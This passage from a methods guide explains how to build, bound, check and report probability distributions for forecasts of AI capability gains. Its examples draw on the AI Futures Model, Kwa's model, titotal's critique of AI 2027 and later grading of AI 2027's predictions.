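The median is 4.1 and the 80% interval is 3.1 to 5.9. The new model has a 22% chance of scoring above 5, which would put it ahead of everyone in a field of 2 million. The 99th percentile is about 9.1, compared with 7.4 under a normal curve. This calculation assumes that the score can rise that far.

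A simulation can also show which input is most worth estimating better. In one analysis of Kwa's timelines model, METR fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others at random and recorded the median date of 99% automation. The two parameters that delayed this date most were how quickly returns to software research diminish and how slowly growth in effective compute turns into automated tasks. In the running example, learning the present score exactly would reduce the SD only from 1.31 to 1.24, while learning the gain exactly would reduce it to 0.42. A better estimate of the slope would therefore be worth much more than further tests of the present model.

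The number of tenfold increases is often uncertain too. Forethought simulated how much progress might follow the automation of AI research, using log-uniform distributions, which make every doubling within a range equally likely. For example, the initial speedup ranges from 2 to 32 times, so it is as likely to be between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The simulation gave about a 60% chance that AIs make at least three years of progress in one year or less, and about a 20% chance that they make at least ten. At tenfold growth a year, three and ten years of progress are 3 and 10 tenfold increases, which would add 3.6 and 12 SDs with a known slope of 1.2.

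### Inputs that move together

The procedure above draws each input separately, which is right only if learning one would tell the estimator nothing about the other. When two inputs correlate at *r*, the variance of their sum gains an extra term:

variance = SD₁² + SD₂² + 2*r* × SD₁ × SD₂

In the running example, the model's current score and its successor's gain are probably positively correlated. If the model is really better than 2.8, that is probably partly because it gained more over its predecessor than expected. The calculation that produced the 2.8 implies a correlation of about 0.4 between the model's score and that gain. If the next gain is similar enough to the last one to keep the full correlation, the SD of the future score rises from 1.31 to 1.46.

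If the estimator is unsure about one fixed slope, each simulation should draw a single value and use it for every tenfold increase. Drawing a new slope for each increase is a more serious mistake, because high and low values cancel over several steps and make the forecast look far more certain than it should.

| Tenfold increases | Mean score | SD, one slope throughout | SD, new slope each time |
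|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

After six tenfold increases, the 80% interval runs from about 6 to 21 if each simulation uses a single slope throughout, and from about 9 to 16 if it draws a new slope for each increase. The first interval is probably more accurate, because most of the uncertainty is about the typical slope rather than how much the slope varies between generations. An estimator who expects some variation can draw one typical slope per simulation and add a small independent error at each step.

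Projections by date usually combine two negatively correlated estimates, the growth rate of effective compute and the slope, in SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute. Ignoring the correlation makes the forecast too wide. Suppose AIs gained 1.2 SDs last year. If effective compute grew tenfold, the slope is 1.2, and if it grew a hundredfold, the slope is 0.6. Either way, another year like the last adds 1.2 SDs. A simulation that draws the slope and the growth rate separately will sometimes pair a slope of 1.2 with hundredfold growth and predict a gain of 2.4 SDs, although that pair is inconsistent with last year's gain. This error can be large because the growth of algorithmic efficiency is so poorly known. For a forecast of the next year or two, projecting SDs per year directly is often safer.

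The AI Futures Model includes a correlation between how quickly AIs improve at coding and at research taste. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share rises to about 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The correlation accounts for only part of this rise, because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives.

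Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast progress afterwards go together. If full automation takes longer, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the first AIs capable of it may use that power inefficiently, leaving more room for quick improvement. A forecaster who shares this doubt should weaken the correlation or reverse its sign, which would change the chance of an early and very fast takeoff even if each input's distribution stayed the same.

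## Setting the upper tail when there are bounds

In the running example, the lognormal distribution has no highest value and gives a 10% chance that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds more than 3 SDs. The estimator should keep this long upper tail when the limit comes from the test, because an AI that beats every person tested could have a true score far higher than the test can show. But if the ability itself has a maximum, the tail should stop there.

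### When an AI beats everyone tested

Suppose an AI beats all 50 people in a random sample. Its percentile in the sample is 100, which corresponds to no finite score. The result is still informative, but it is censored, meaning it shows only that the score lies beyond some value. If the better performer always wins, an AI with score *s* beats one random person with probability Φ(*s*) and all 50 with probability Φ(*s*)⁵⁰.

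| True score | Chance of beating all 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

Winning every comparison is therefore strong evidence against a score below 1.5. But it barely helps distinguish a score of 4 from a score of 40, because an AI at either score would nearly always win them all.

To get a distribution from this, the estimator needs a prior, a belief about the score held before the test. A common choice is to treat every percentile as equally likely. With that prior, the probability after the sweep that the AI's true percentile (as a fraction) is below *p* is *p*⁵¹. The median is 0.9865, which corresponds to a score of 2.2, and the 90% interval for the score runs from 1.6 to 3.1.

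The 3.1 comes from the prior and is not a finding about the AI. Making all percentiles equally likely is the same as putting a standard normal distribution on the score. That is a strange assumption for a machine, because it treats the AI as a person drawn at random from the profession, with a 1 in 740 chance of scoring above 3 before any testing. The next table shows the results for wider priors, all normal and centred on 0.

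| SD of the prior | Median score after the sweep | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all percentiles equally likely) | 2.2 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 6.8 |

The lower end rises by only half an SD from the first row to the last, while the upper end rises by 3.7.

A flat prior, which makes every score equally likely, has the same problem. It needs an upper limit for its probabilities to add up to 1, and the answer depends mostly on where the estimator sets that limit. The median after the sweep is 5.6 if scores run from 0 to 9, and 8.6 if they run from 0 to 15.

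A projection from an earlier model usually makes a better prior. In the running example, the estimator expects the next model to have a median score of 4.1, with an 80% interval of 3.1 to 5.9. Even at 3.1, the model would have a 95% chance of beating all 50 people, so doing so should barely change the estimate. A single loss would be much more informative, because an AI at 4.1 would lose to one of the 50 only about once in 1,000 such tests. It would suggest that the projection is too high or that luck affects the results.

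Combining a projection with a censored result takes one extra step in a simulation. After drawing each score *s* from the projection, the program keeps it with probability Φ(*s*)⁵⁰. The scores it keeps form the new distribution.

### Getting past the ceiling of a test

Recruiting more people of the same kind is an inefficient way to learn about the upper tail. If all percentiles are equally likely beforehand, beating 500 people gives a median score of 3.0, and beating 5,000 gives 3.6.

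Comparing an AI with stronger people is more informative. Suppose a company's researchers form a bell curve centred 1.5 SDs above their field's median, with the same spread as the field. If an AI beats all 50 of the researchers it is tested against, the median estimate of its ability is 2.2 SDs above the company's median, or 3.7 SDs above the field's. To support the same estimate using ordinary members of the field, the AI would have to beat more than 6,000 of them. The conversion assumes that the company's bell curve holds at the top, which a test of 50 people can't check.

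Exams have a similar problem at the top mark. If 1% of people get full marks, an AI that also gets full marks scores at least 2.33, and repeating the exam won't show how much more. Gains measured on such an exam are censored too. If the previous model scored 1.0, the new one gained at least 1.33, and an estimator who enters exactly 1.33 in a table of past gains will underestimate the slope.

GPT-4's gain of 1.4 SDs on the verbal GRE may be an underestimate because the version able to read images almost reached the maximum score, as Greenblatt notes in a Redwood Research essay. It is safest to record the gain as "1.4 or more" and use other exams to estimate how much larger it could plausibly be.

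A measure with no maximum score avoids the ceiling. For example, TasteVal's compute multiplier can keep rising after a model passes the best human attempt.

### Perfect performance and diminishing returns

When the ability itself has a limit, a better test wouldn't reveal a higher score. The firmest limits come from tasks that an AI can do perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than never making a mistake. If 30% of adults play perfectly, a perfect AI is ahead of only the other 70%, so its score can't exceed 0.52, however capable it is at other things.

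A test's maximum score is weaker evidence of a limit on ability, because it may result from how the test is marked. For example, a better answer key would raise the ceiling of roughly 87% on TASTE even if the models taking the test stayed the same.

Tasks with real ceilings make some definitions of superintelligence impossible to satisfy in full. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. No AI could have such a lead on tasks where the best humans are already close to perfect. The word "virtually" allows for a few such tasks, but a forecaster who thinks they are common should expect AI to miss the milestone because of these ceilings rather than a lack of ability.

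Diminishing returns are a softer limit, where the AI's score can keep rising but each additional SD adds less practical value. Greenblatt thinks that in some fields, being 6 SDs better than the best human might not make an AI much better in practice. He suggests looking for early signs of diminishing returns by comparing people 2 SDs above the mean with the best in their field. If the best achieve far more, returns probably don't fall sharply just above their level.

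He thinks AI research passes that check because the best researcher at a company seems much better than the median one at getting results from a given amount of compute. But he also thinks returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range, since an AI 6 SDs above the best person would be beyond all the variation anyone has observed.

An estimator who expects diminishing returns should apply them to the output multiplier, not to the score. Lowering the score as well would count them twice. It would also give wrong answers to questions about rank, such as how many people could catch the AI's mistakes. Greenblatt adds that a limit in one field may not hold an AI back much overall, because the AI can often reach the same goal in another way.

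### How far could software improve?

Physical and algorithmic limits certainly exist, but nobody knows where the algorithmic ones are. For Forethought's study of how much progress might follow the automation of AI research, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much more efficiently the best possible software could learn than the human brain does. They first put the difference at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, then lowered the upper end to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

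They reached these totals by listing ways a machine could learn better than a brain and guessing the size of each. Better data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm might make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. The list also included the brain's limited experience for its size and the physical constraints under which it evolved.

One reader added up the upper ends and got 14 tenfold increases instead of 12:

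5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14

Davidson accepted the correction but kept 10 in the main results. Davidson then reran the simulation with an upper end of 16, to allow for some of the individual guesses also being too low. The chance of at least three years of progress in less than a year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%. The limit had little effect on moderate outcomes because few of those simulations reached it, but it was one of the most important inputs for the most extreme outcomes.

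Even after the sum is corrected, 14 is not the right upper end, because adding the seven upper ends makes sense only if all seven guesses are too low together. If the guesses are instead independent 80% intervals, symmetric on a log scale and with the same ratio of upper to lower end, the total has an 80% interval of about 7 to 11. The errors are probably not independent, because they come from similar conversations with a few people, so the right interval is somewhere between 7 to 11 and 4 to 14.

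Critics also make the more basic objection that nothing in the method rules out far larger numbers. If better data could make learning 300 times as efficient, they see no reason why it couldn't make it 3,000 or 3 million times as efficient. Known physical laws barely restrict the answer. Davidson conceded that the estimate of the limit involved a fair amount of guesswork and is more uncertain than the simulation assumed, but argued that the guesses still carry some information. Ten tenfold increases would exceed all the efficiency gains in machine learning so far, and software progress could stall well before any ultimate limit as new ideas become harder to find.

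The historical comparison is weaker than it first appears. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and it found no gains much larger than that. These figures measure the compute needed to reproduce an old level of performance, whereas a limit on software concerns the best performance anyone could get from a fixed amount of compute, which may have much more room to improve. Other technologies have also improved by more. The cost of transistors fell by a factor of about 100 million between 1969 and 2005, though this is a hand-picked example.

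The number of calculations an ordinary computer can do per joule has a firmer limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). Davidson's rough estimate of this limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ per joule, so hardware could become about 600,000 times as efficient as the brain. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could exceed that. The energy limit doesn't restrict how much a good algorithm could learn from each calculation.

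At a slope of 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, 4 to 10 tenfold increases equal 4.8 to 12 SDs, and 14 equal about 17. The single tenfold increase in the running example is unlikely to reach such a limit. Greenblatt's forecast of six tenfold increases in the first year after full automation could reach it if the AI company's software is already as efficient as the brain and the true limit is near 4. If the software is still well behind the brain at that point, the company has more room to improve it. More computer chips would also raise effective compute after software had stopped improving.

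### The limit on taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model caps research taste, and in its last stage AIs level off at what the developers call the limits of intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, these limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't greatly change the time to superintelligence.

A made-up limit shows how both can be true. Let *L* be the highest possible taste as a multiple of the median researcher's, and let *M* be the taste that the exponential formula gives. One way to make taste level off is

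taste = *L* × (1 − exp(−*M*/*L*))

Without a limit, an AI needs a score of about 9.3 to have 51 times the median researcher's taste. If *L* is 200, it needs 9.6. If *L* is 60, it needs 11.2, and if *L* is below 51, it can never reach that level. A limit well above the milestone barely affects the forecast, so the developers' finding suggests that their limit is usually well above superintelligence, but it isn't independent evidence that the real limit is.

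Progress in the model can also stall for a reason unrelated to the limit. In some simulations, the feedback loop between better AIs and faster research fizzles out, and progress resumes when the company gets the additional compute its AIs need to reach superintelligence. An estimator should represent this with a lower slope or fewer tenfold increases, because a bound would wrongly imply that more compute wouldn't help.

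### Why human variation doesn't limit AIs

Greenblatt's guess that human variation ends 7 to 9 SDs above the median does not provide an upper bound for AI ability, because it is about human brains, which have to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn within one lifetime. Developers can build a larger network, give it more power and train it on more text than anyone could read.

In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt forecasts AIs at about 11 SDs. He says this is probably well outside human variability, though "perhaps not by a huge qualitative margin" on most tasks.

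Cutting the distribution off at 9 would badly distort a long forecast. If the model in the running example starts at 2.8 and gets six tenfold increases, about 60% of simulations end above 9. Discarding them would mean confidently claiming that machines can't exceed 9, based on a guess about human biology. With a single tenfold increase, the mistake would be harder to notice because only about 1% of simulations end above 9.

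### Applying a known bound

Suppose the estimator has good reason to think that the AI in the running example can gain at most 3 more SDs. This distance between the present score and the bound is the headroom, *H*. The lognormal puts 10% of its probability above *H*. The table compares several ways to handle that 10%.

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Chance of a gain above 2.7 |
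|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 3.00 | 13% |
| Truncation | 0.48 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.26 | 3% |
| Clipping | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 3.00 | 13% |
| Gradual saturation | 0.46 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 0.7% |
| Late saturation | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 2.52 | 7% |
| Scaled beta | 0.43 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 2.04 | 0.4% |

Truncation removes all gains above 3 and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. A simulation does this by redrawing whenever a gain is above 3. Every remaining gain becomes 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely, so the median falls to 1.12.

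This treats the scenarios with large gains as mistaken from the start. It suits a quantity that can't take certain values by definition. For example, an AI can't do more than 100% of a job's tasks, so a draw of 120% can't be right.

Clipping replaces every gain above 3 with exactly 3. The median stays at 1.22, and 10% of the probability is now at exactly 3. Clipping represents the belief that the AI may well improve as fast as the lognormal suggests, but will stop when it reaches the limit. Learning about the limit is then no reason to expect slower improvement below it, just as learning that a device caps a car's speed at 130 kilometres an hour is no reason to think its engine is weak.

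Clipping usually makes more sense than truncation when the bound is a limit on ability. Discovering that no AI can gain more than 3 SDs isn't evidence about whether this model learns quickly. Truncation would still shift probability towards slow learning, raising the chance of a gain below 1 SD from 39% to 43%.

The weakness of clipping is the lump at the bound. It implies that an AI improves at full speed until it suddenly stops, whereas most abilities probably become harder to improve as they approach perfection. Smooth saturation allows for that. If *x* is the gain the AI would make without a bound, and each further improvement shrinks in proportion to the headroom left, the actual gain is

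*H* × (1 − exp(−*x*/*H*))

With a headroom of 3, an unbounded gain of 1.22 becomes 1.01 and an unbounded gain of 3 becomes 1.90. The reduction compounds over several steps, so at 1.22 SDs per tenfold increase, three increases would add 2.1 SDs with a bound, compared with 3.7 without one.

Gradual saturation slows the AI from the first step, which may be too pessimistic when the bound is far away. A curve that bends later is

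*x* / (1 + (*x*/*H*)⁴)^(1/4)

This hardly changes a gain of 1.22 but reduces a gain of 3 to 2.52. A power higher than 4 would make the bend sharper, and a very high power would be practically the same as clipping. The power is also a guess, but past models may provide some evidence. If recent gains were already shrinking as scores rose, the gradual curve is more plausible.

The scaled beta distribution starts from the headroom instead of modifying an unbounded curve. A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, so multiplying it by *H* gives a distribution from 0 to *H*. It suits an estimator who thinks naturally about what share of the remaining distance the AI will cover. If that share has mean *m* and variance *v*, the two settings of the beta distribution are

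*a* = *m* × *c* and *b* = (1 − *m*) × *c*, where *c* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1

Suppose the estimator expects the AI to cover 40% of the headroom, with an SD of 20 percentage points. Then *m* is 0.4, *v* is 0.04 and *c* is 5, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, which gives the last row of the table. The curve drops to zero at the bound, so gains close to it are very unlikely. An estimator who thinks the AI might well reach the limit should choose a *b* of 1 or less, or use clipping.

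Before applying any of these methods, the estimator should check whether the original interval already allowed for the bound. Someone who gave 3 as the 90th percentile because nothing much higher seemed possible has already included the bound. Applying saturation as well would count it twice, so it would be better to fit a scaled beta to the original judgement.

The exact choice of bound matters less when the bound is far out in the tail. With a headroom of 6.2, which the lognormal exceeds 1% of the time, clipping lowers the mean gain only from 1.56 to about 1.55. A distant bound can still matter when the estimator converts scores into output, because it keeps the average output finite. With a headroom of 3 and a *k* of 0.42, the gain can multiply output by at most 3.5.

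### Bounding the score instead of the gain

A real limit usually applies to the AI's final score, so the headroom depends on the present score, which is uncertain. Suppose the highest possible score is 5.8. The headroom is 3 at the central estimate of 2.8, but it is 2.6 if the present score is really 3.2, and 3.4 if it is really 2.4.

The simulation should therefore draw a present score, add a gain and apply the limit to the total. In the running example, about 11% of totals exceed 5.8. Clipping them leaves the median at 4.1 and lowers the mean from 4.4 to 4.2. Limiting every gain to 3 instead would allow some totals above 5.8, which the estimator believes are impossible, and would rule out scores that some weaker starting models could reach.

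### When nobody knows where the bound is

Most real bounds are uncertain, and a single best guess makes the upper tail look better known than it is. The remedy is to draw a new bound in each simulation. With clipping, if the bound is independent of the gain, the result has a simple formula:

chance of a gain above *x* = chance that the unbounded gain exceeds *x* × chance that the headroom exceeds *x*

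Suppose the estimator thinks the headroom is equally likely to be 2 SDs, 3 SDs, 5 SDs or unlimited. Without a bound, the gain would exceed 4 SDs 4.5% of the time. The headroom exceeds 4 SDs in half the cases, so the chance of a gain above 4 SDs is about 2.3%. The resulting distribution of gains has a median of 1.22 SDs, a mean of 1.45 and a 90th percentile of 2.7. Its 99th percentile is 5, compared with 3 when the headroom is known to be 3 and 6.2 when there is no bound.

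In August 2026, Halstead applied clipping with an uncertain bound to time instead of ability, capping the time from full coding automation to AIs that match top experts. The cap was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or absent. This shortens the slow tail, so it shifts the forecast toward faster progress.

Under this formula, the caps multiply the model's chance of a transition longer than two years by three-quarters, longer than five years by a half, and longer than ten years by a quarter. If the model alone gave a 40% chance of more than five years, the capped forecast would give 20%. These figures ignore Halstead's later reweighting of the simulations to match a separate forecast of when coding will be automated.

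Halstead wrote that allowing for faster hardware production would make transitions of five years or more "quite unlikely". It is debatable whether a 20% chance fits that description. For the chance to fall to 10%, only a quarter of the simulations could have a cap above five years. Working backwards from a probability like this is a useful check on any uncertain bound, because people often have a clearer idea of how likely an extreme outcome is than of where the limit lies.

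Halstead drew the caps independently of everything else in the simulation. This keeps the method simple, but AIs that improve quickly would probably also speed up hardware production sooner, so short caps should be more common in simulations where progress is already fast. Bounds on ability can also be connected to the slope. If a new kind of training makes AIs learn faster, it may also raise the highest score they can reach, and simulations with the fastest progress should then tend to have the highest bounds. Drawing the slope and the bound independently would make the upper tail too short.

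Drawing the bound independently can also put it below the AI's present score. Suppose an estimator's distribution for the highest possible score is normal, at 6 ± 1.5, and the present score is 2.8 ± 0.42. In about 2% of simulations, the present score exceeds the maximum. This is impossible, so the program should discard those draws and redraw both numbers. Truncation is the right method here because the AI's present score is evidence about where the limit can be.

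## Checking and reporting the finished distribution

An estimator can build a distribution by sensible steps and still end up with one they don't believe. Before publishing it, they should restate it as plain claims, find out which inputs affect it most, and check how accurate similar past estimates were.

### Reading the distribution back

In the running example, a model at 2.8 SDs gets a tenfold increase in effective compute, which adds 0.5 to 3 SDs with 80% confidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the 2.8 as exact and ignore any bound. An estimator who chooses the lognormal gain is then claiming that, in a profession of 2 million people:

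- the new model is as likely as not to have fewer than 60 people ahead of it
- there is a 1 in 10 chance that about 1,000 people or more are still ahead
- there is a 1 in 5 chance that it passes 5 SDs and beats everyone
- there is a 1 in 100 chance that it passes 9 SDs, about where Greenblatt guesses human variation ends.

Most people find these claims easier to judge than a log-SD of 0.70. If a claim seems absurd, the estimator should revise the interval or the shape.

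The shape matters a lot here. This table compares the lognormal with a normal fitted to the same interval.

| Chance of a score above | Lognormal gain | Normal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 71% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 5.8 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 1% | 3 in a million |

The columns agree at 5.8 because both curves have a 90th percentile gain of 3. The normal puts more of its probability in the upper part of the interval, so it gives a higher chance of passing 5. Beyond 5.8, its tail shrinks much faster than the lognormal's. A score of 9 requires a gain of 6.2, which is 4.6 SDs above the normal's mean but only 2.3 log-SDs above the lognormal's median.

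So neither curve is always the more cautious choice. A company that will hire more human auditors if the chance of a score above 5 is at least 25% would hire them under the normal but not the lognormal. A government that prepares for any chance above 1 in 1,000 of a score above 9 would prepare under the lognormal but not the normal.

If a decision depends on one threshold, it is better to ask experts directly how likely the AI is to pass it than to read the answer off a curve fitted to two other points. An estimator who can't choose between a normal and a lognormal can mix them. Even a 10% weight on the lognormal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 9, about 400 times the chance under the normal alone.

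Kokotajlo did this kind of check on the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its output clashed with his intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away. He mostly trusted the model and kept its median, but widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that nobody will have built human-level AI by 2050.

### Finding the input that matters

The next check varies one input at a time while the others keep their distributions. In the running example, with the present score uncertain again, the chance of passing 5 is 22%. Suppose the estimator is also unsure how much compute the next model will get, with an 80% interval from 0.5 to 1.5 tenfold increases. The table shows the chance of passing 5 with each input at either end of its interval. In the two rows that vary the other inputs, the compute increase stays at tenfold.

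| Input | Low value | High value | Chance of passing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present score | 2.26 | 3.34 | 12% to 33% |
| Tenfold increases | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% to 41% |
| SDs per tenfold increase | 0.5 | 3 | almost 0 to 97% |

The slope matters most here too, so a reader who disagrees with the forecast should look there first.

Larger models can depend just as heavily on one guess. In the note that introduced Kwa's 8-parameter model, METR reports that a single one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the arrival of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, *d*, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of METR's time horizon is than the one before. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor, the time for infinitely many doublings is

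*t* + *td* + *td*² + … = *t* / (1 − *d*)

With a *t* of 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months if *d* is 0.9, after 100 months if *d* is 0.95, and never if *d* is 1. The model applies *d* to effective compute, so these figures assume that compute grows steadily. Past data can't distinguish well between such similar values of *d*.

The effect of *d* depends on the other inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, setting *d* to 1 with Kokotajlo's December 2025 values delayed the predicted date of full coding automation by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four months, as it recently had, the predicted date was 2030.

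Kwa avoided the problem by leaving out time horizons. In this simpler model, the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Steeply diminishing returns to software research delay 99% automation only to 2034. Slow automation alone delays it to 2036 only if software must become more than 37 times as efficient to raise the share of automated tasks from 50% to 73%.

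This stability comes partly from the model's assumptions. Removing a parameter from a model amounts to fixing it at one value, and Kwa's S-shaped curve rules out the possibilities that *d* was meant to represent. Critics think the simple model assigns an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040.

The AI Futures Project argues for detailed models because forecasters would otherwise adjust for the missing factors by intuition, and nobody could inspect the adjustment. A detailed model also shows which arguments deserve attention. That is a good reason to include a factor, as long as the forecasters publish how much the answer depends on it. The 2049 date, for example, is useful because it showed everyone what to measure next. The project's August 2026 forecasts depend much less on *d*, because they rely mainly on how much AIs speed up programmers.

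### titotal's critique

Varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the equations. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, the predecessor of the AI Futures Model. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* followed in December 2025.

Some of titotal's objections were about missing uncertainty. The model drew most of its inputs from lognormal distributions, but every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and every one with accelerating growth used a *d* of exactly 0.9. Lifland later gave *d* a distribution. The authors thought doing the same for the starting horizon was reasonable but would make little difference.

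They were right that it would make little difference, which was one of titotal's complaints. The formula *t* / (1 − *d*) doesn't contain the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This reply is fair, and it shows a weakness of varying inputs one at a time. Changing only one of two linked inputs can produce a combination that nobody believes.

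titotal also showed that very different curves fit the same history. Two of them, each with three adjustable numbers, matched METR's data about equally well, but one implied an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed with this point, yet said they should have given accelerating growth more than the 45% weight it had. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards eventually.

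That argument supports a bend at some point, but not one that starts now at 10% per doubling. Lifland's intuition is that doublings become substantially easier only once horizons reach weeks or months, and he concedes that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons.

Another error appeared when titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years. The cause was a bug in how the model interpolated the speedup between the present (1.1 times) and the arrival of superhuman coders (8.5 times). At the halfway point, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months.

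One of the authors' sensitivity tests was also too narrow. They reported that changing the assumed maximum score on an AI research benchmark hardly affected the forecast. But they tried only maximums between 1.75 and 2.25, all above the 1.5 that AIs had to reach in the forecast. As titotal pointed out, AIs would never reach that score if the maximum were 1.4. The authors have since clarified that their claim covered only the range they tested.

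After all the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors call revisions of this size normal in a young field. If so, a new model of similar complexity probably contains errors that shift its median by a year or two, and forecasters should allow for them by making its distribution wider than the one the simulations produce.

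### Scoring past estimates

Once results come in, an estimator can score old distributions against them. Counting how often 80% intervals contain the actual result is a useful first check, but someone could do well on it by making some intervals enormous and others tiny. Two common scoring rules use the whole distribution.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecast assigned to the outcome, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS is the size of the error.

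Suppose the new model in the running example turns out to have gained either 1 SD or a surprising 6 SDs. The two shapes would score as follows.

| Actual gain | Log score, lognormal | Log score, normal | CRPS, lognormal | CRPS, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.19 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 6 | −4.9 | −10.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

If the gain turns out to be 1, the lognormal scores better under both rules. If it turns out to be 6, the lognormal has a much better log score, because it gave that outcome about 230 times the density. The normal has a slightly better CRPS, because most of its probability was a little closer to 6, even though it gave almost no probability to a gain that large.

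The log score is better for anyone who cares about extreme outcomes, while the CRPS penalizes a single surprise less. A forecaster with only a few results should report both, since one outlier can dominate an average log score.

Nobody observes an AI's true score, so the forecaster has to predict a test result, which means adding the test's error to the distribution first. If the AI beats everyone tested, the log score should use the forecast probability of that outcome instead of a density.

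### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027 describes one course of events in detail and doesn't attach a probability to each number, so neither rule applies to the scenario itself. AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), grades it by speed instead. It compares each measured quantity with the scenario to calculate how fast progress is relative to the prediction. In February 2026, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicts that AIs will begin to take over AI research at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which delays the start to late 2027.

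The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The figure also depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

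Individual predictions missed in both directions. In the scenario, AIs reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a separate survey, whose forecasters also overestimated scores on that benchmark and underestimated revenue.

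By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The measure of how much AIs speed up AI research was then well behind the others, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it started. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's new estimate that AI-driven acceleration was 5 months ahead of the scenario. Such a quick reversal suggests both that progress sped up and that this quantity is hard to measure.

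The grading is unusually open and is good evidence that the scenario was roughly right about speed. It can't show whether the stated uncertainty was too wide or too narrow. Checking that would require scoring the published probabilities over many forecasts.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the checks. For the running example, a full report could look like this.

| Item | Statement |
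|---|---|
| Population | Professional software engineers |
| Task | Fixing bugs in unfamiliar code |
| Conditions | One copy of the model, the usual programming tools, one working day |
| Quantiles | Median 4.1, 80% interval 3.1 to 5.9, 99th percentile 9.1 |
| Shape | Normal present score of 2.8 ± 0.42, plus a lognormal gain from one tenfold increase in effective compute |
| Bounds | None applied |
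| Judgement in the tail | No data above 5.9; a normal gain would put the 99th percentile at 7.0 |

The last row matters because the two shapes have nearly the same 80% interval, so a reader who saw only the interval couldn't tell which shape the estimator had used.

The report should also state whether a headline number is the median or the most likely value, because the two differ when a distribution is skewed. The year in AI 2027's title was close to its authors' most likely year, but many readers took it as their median. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The authors added a clarifying note to the website in November 2025.

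Detailed scenarios have a related problem, which Lifland discusses in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. A story that always takes the most likely next step would therefore leave it out, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 52%.

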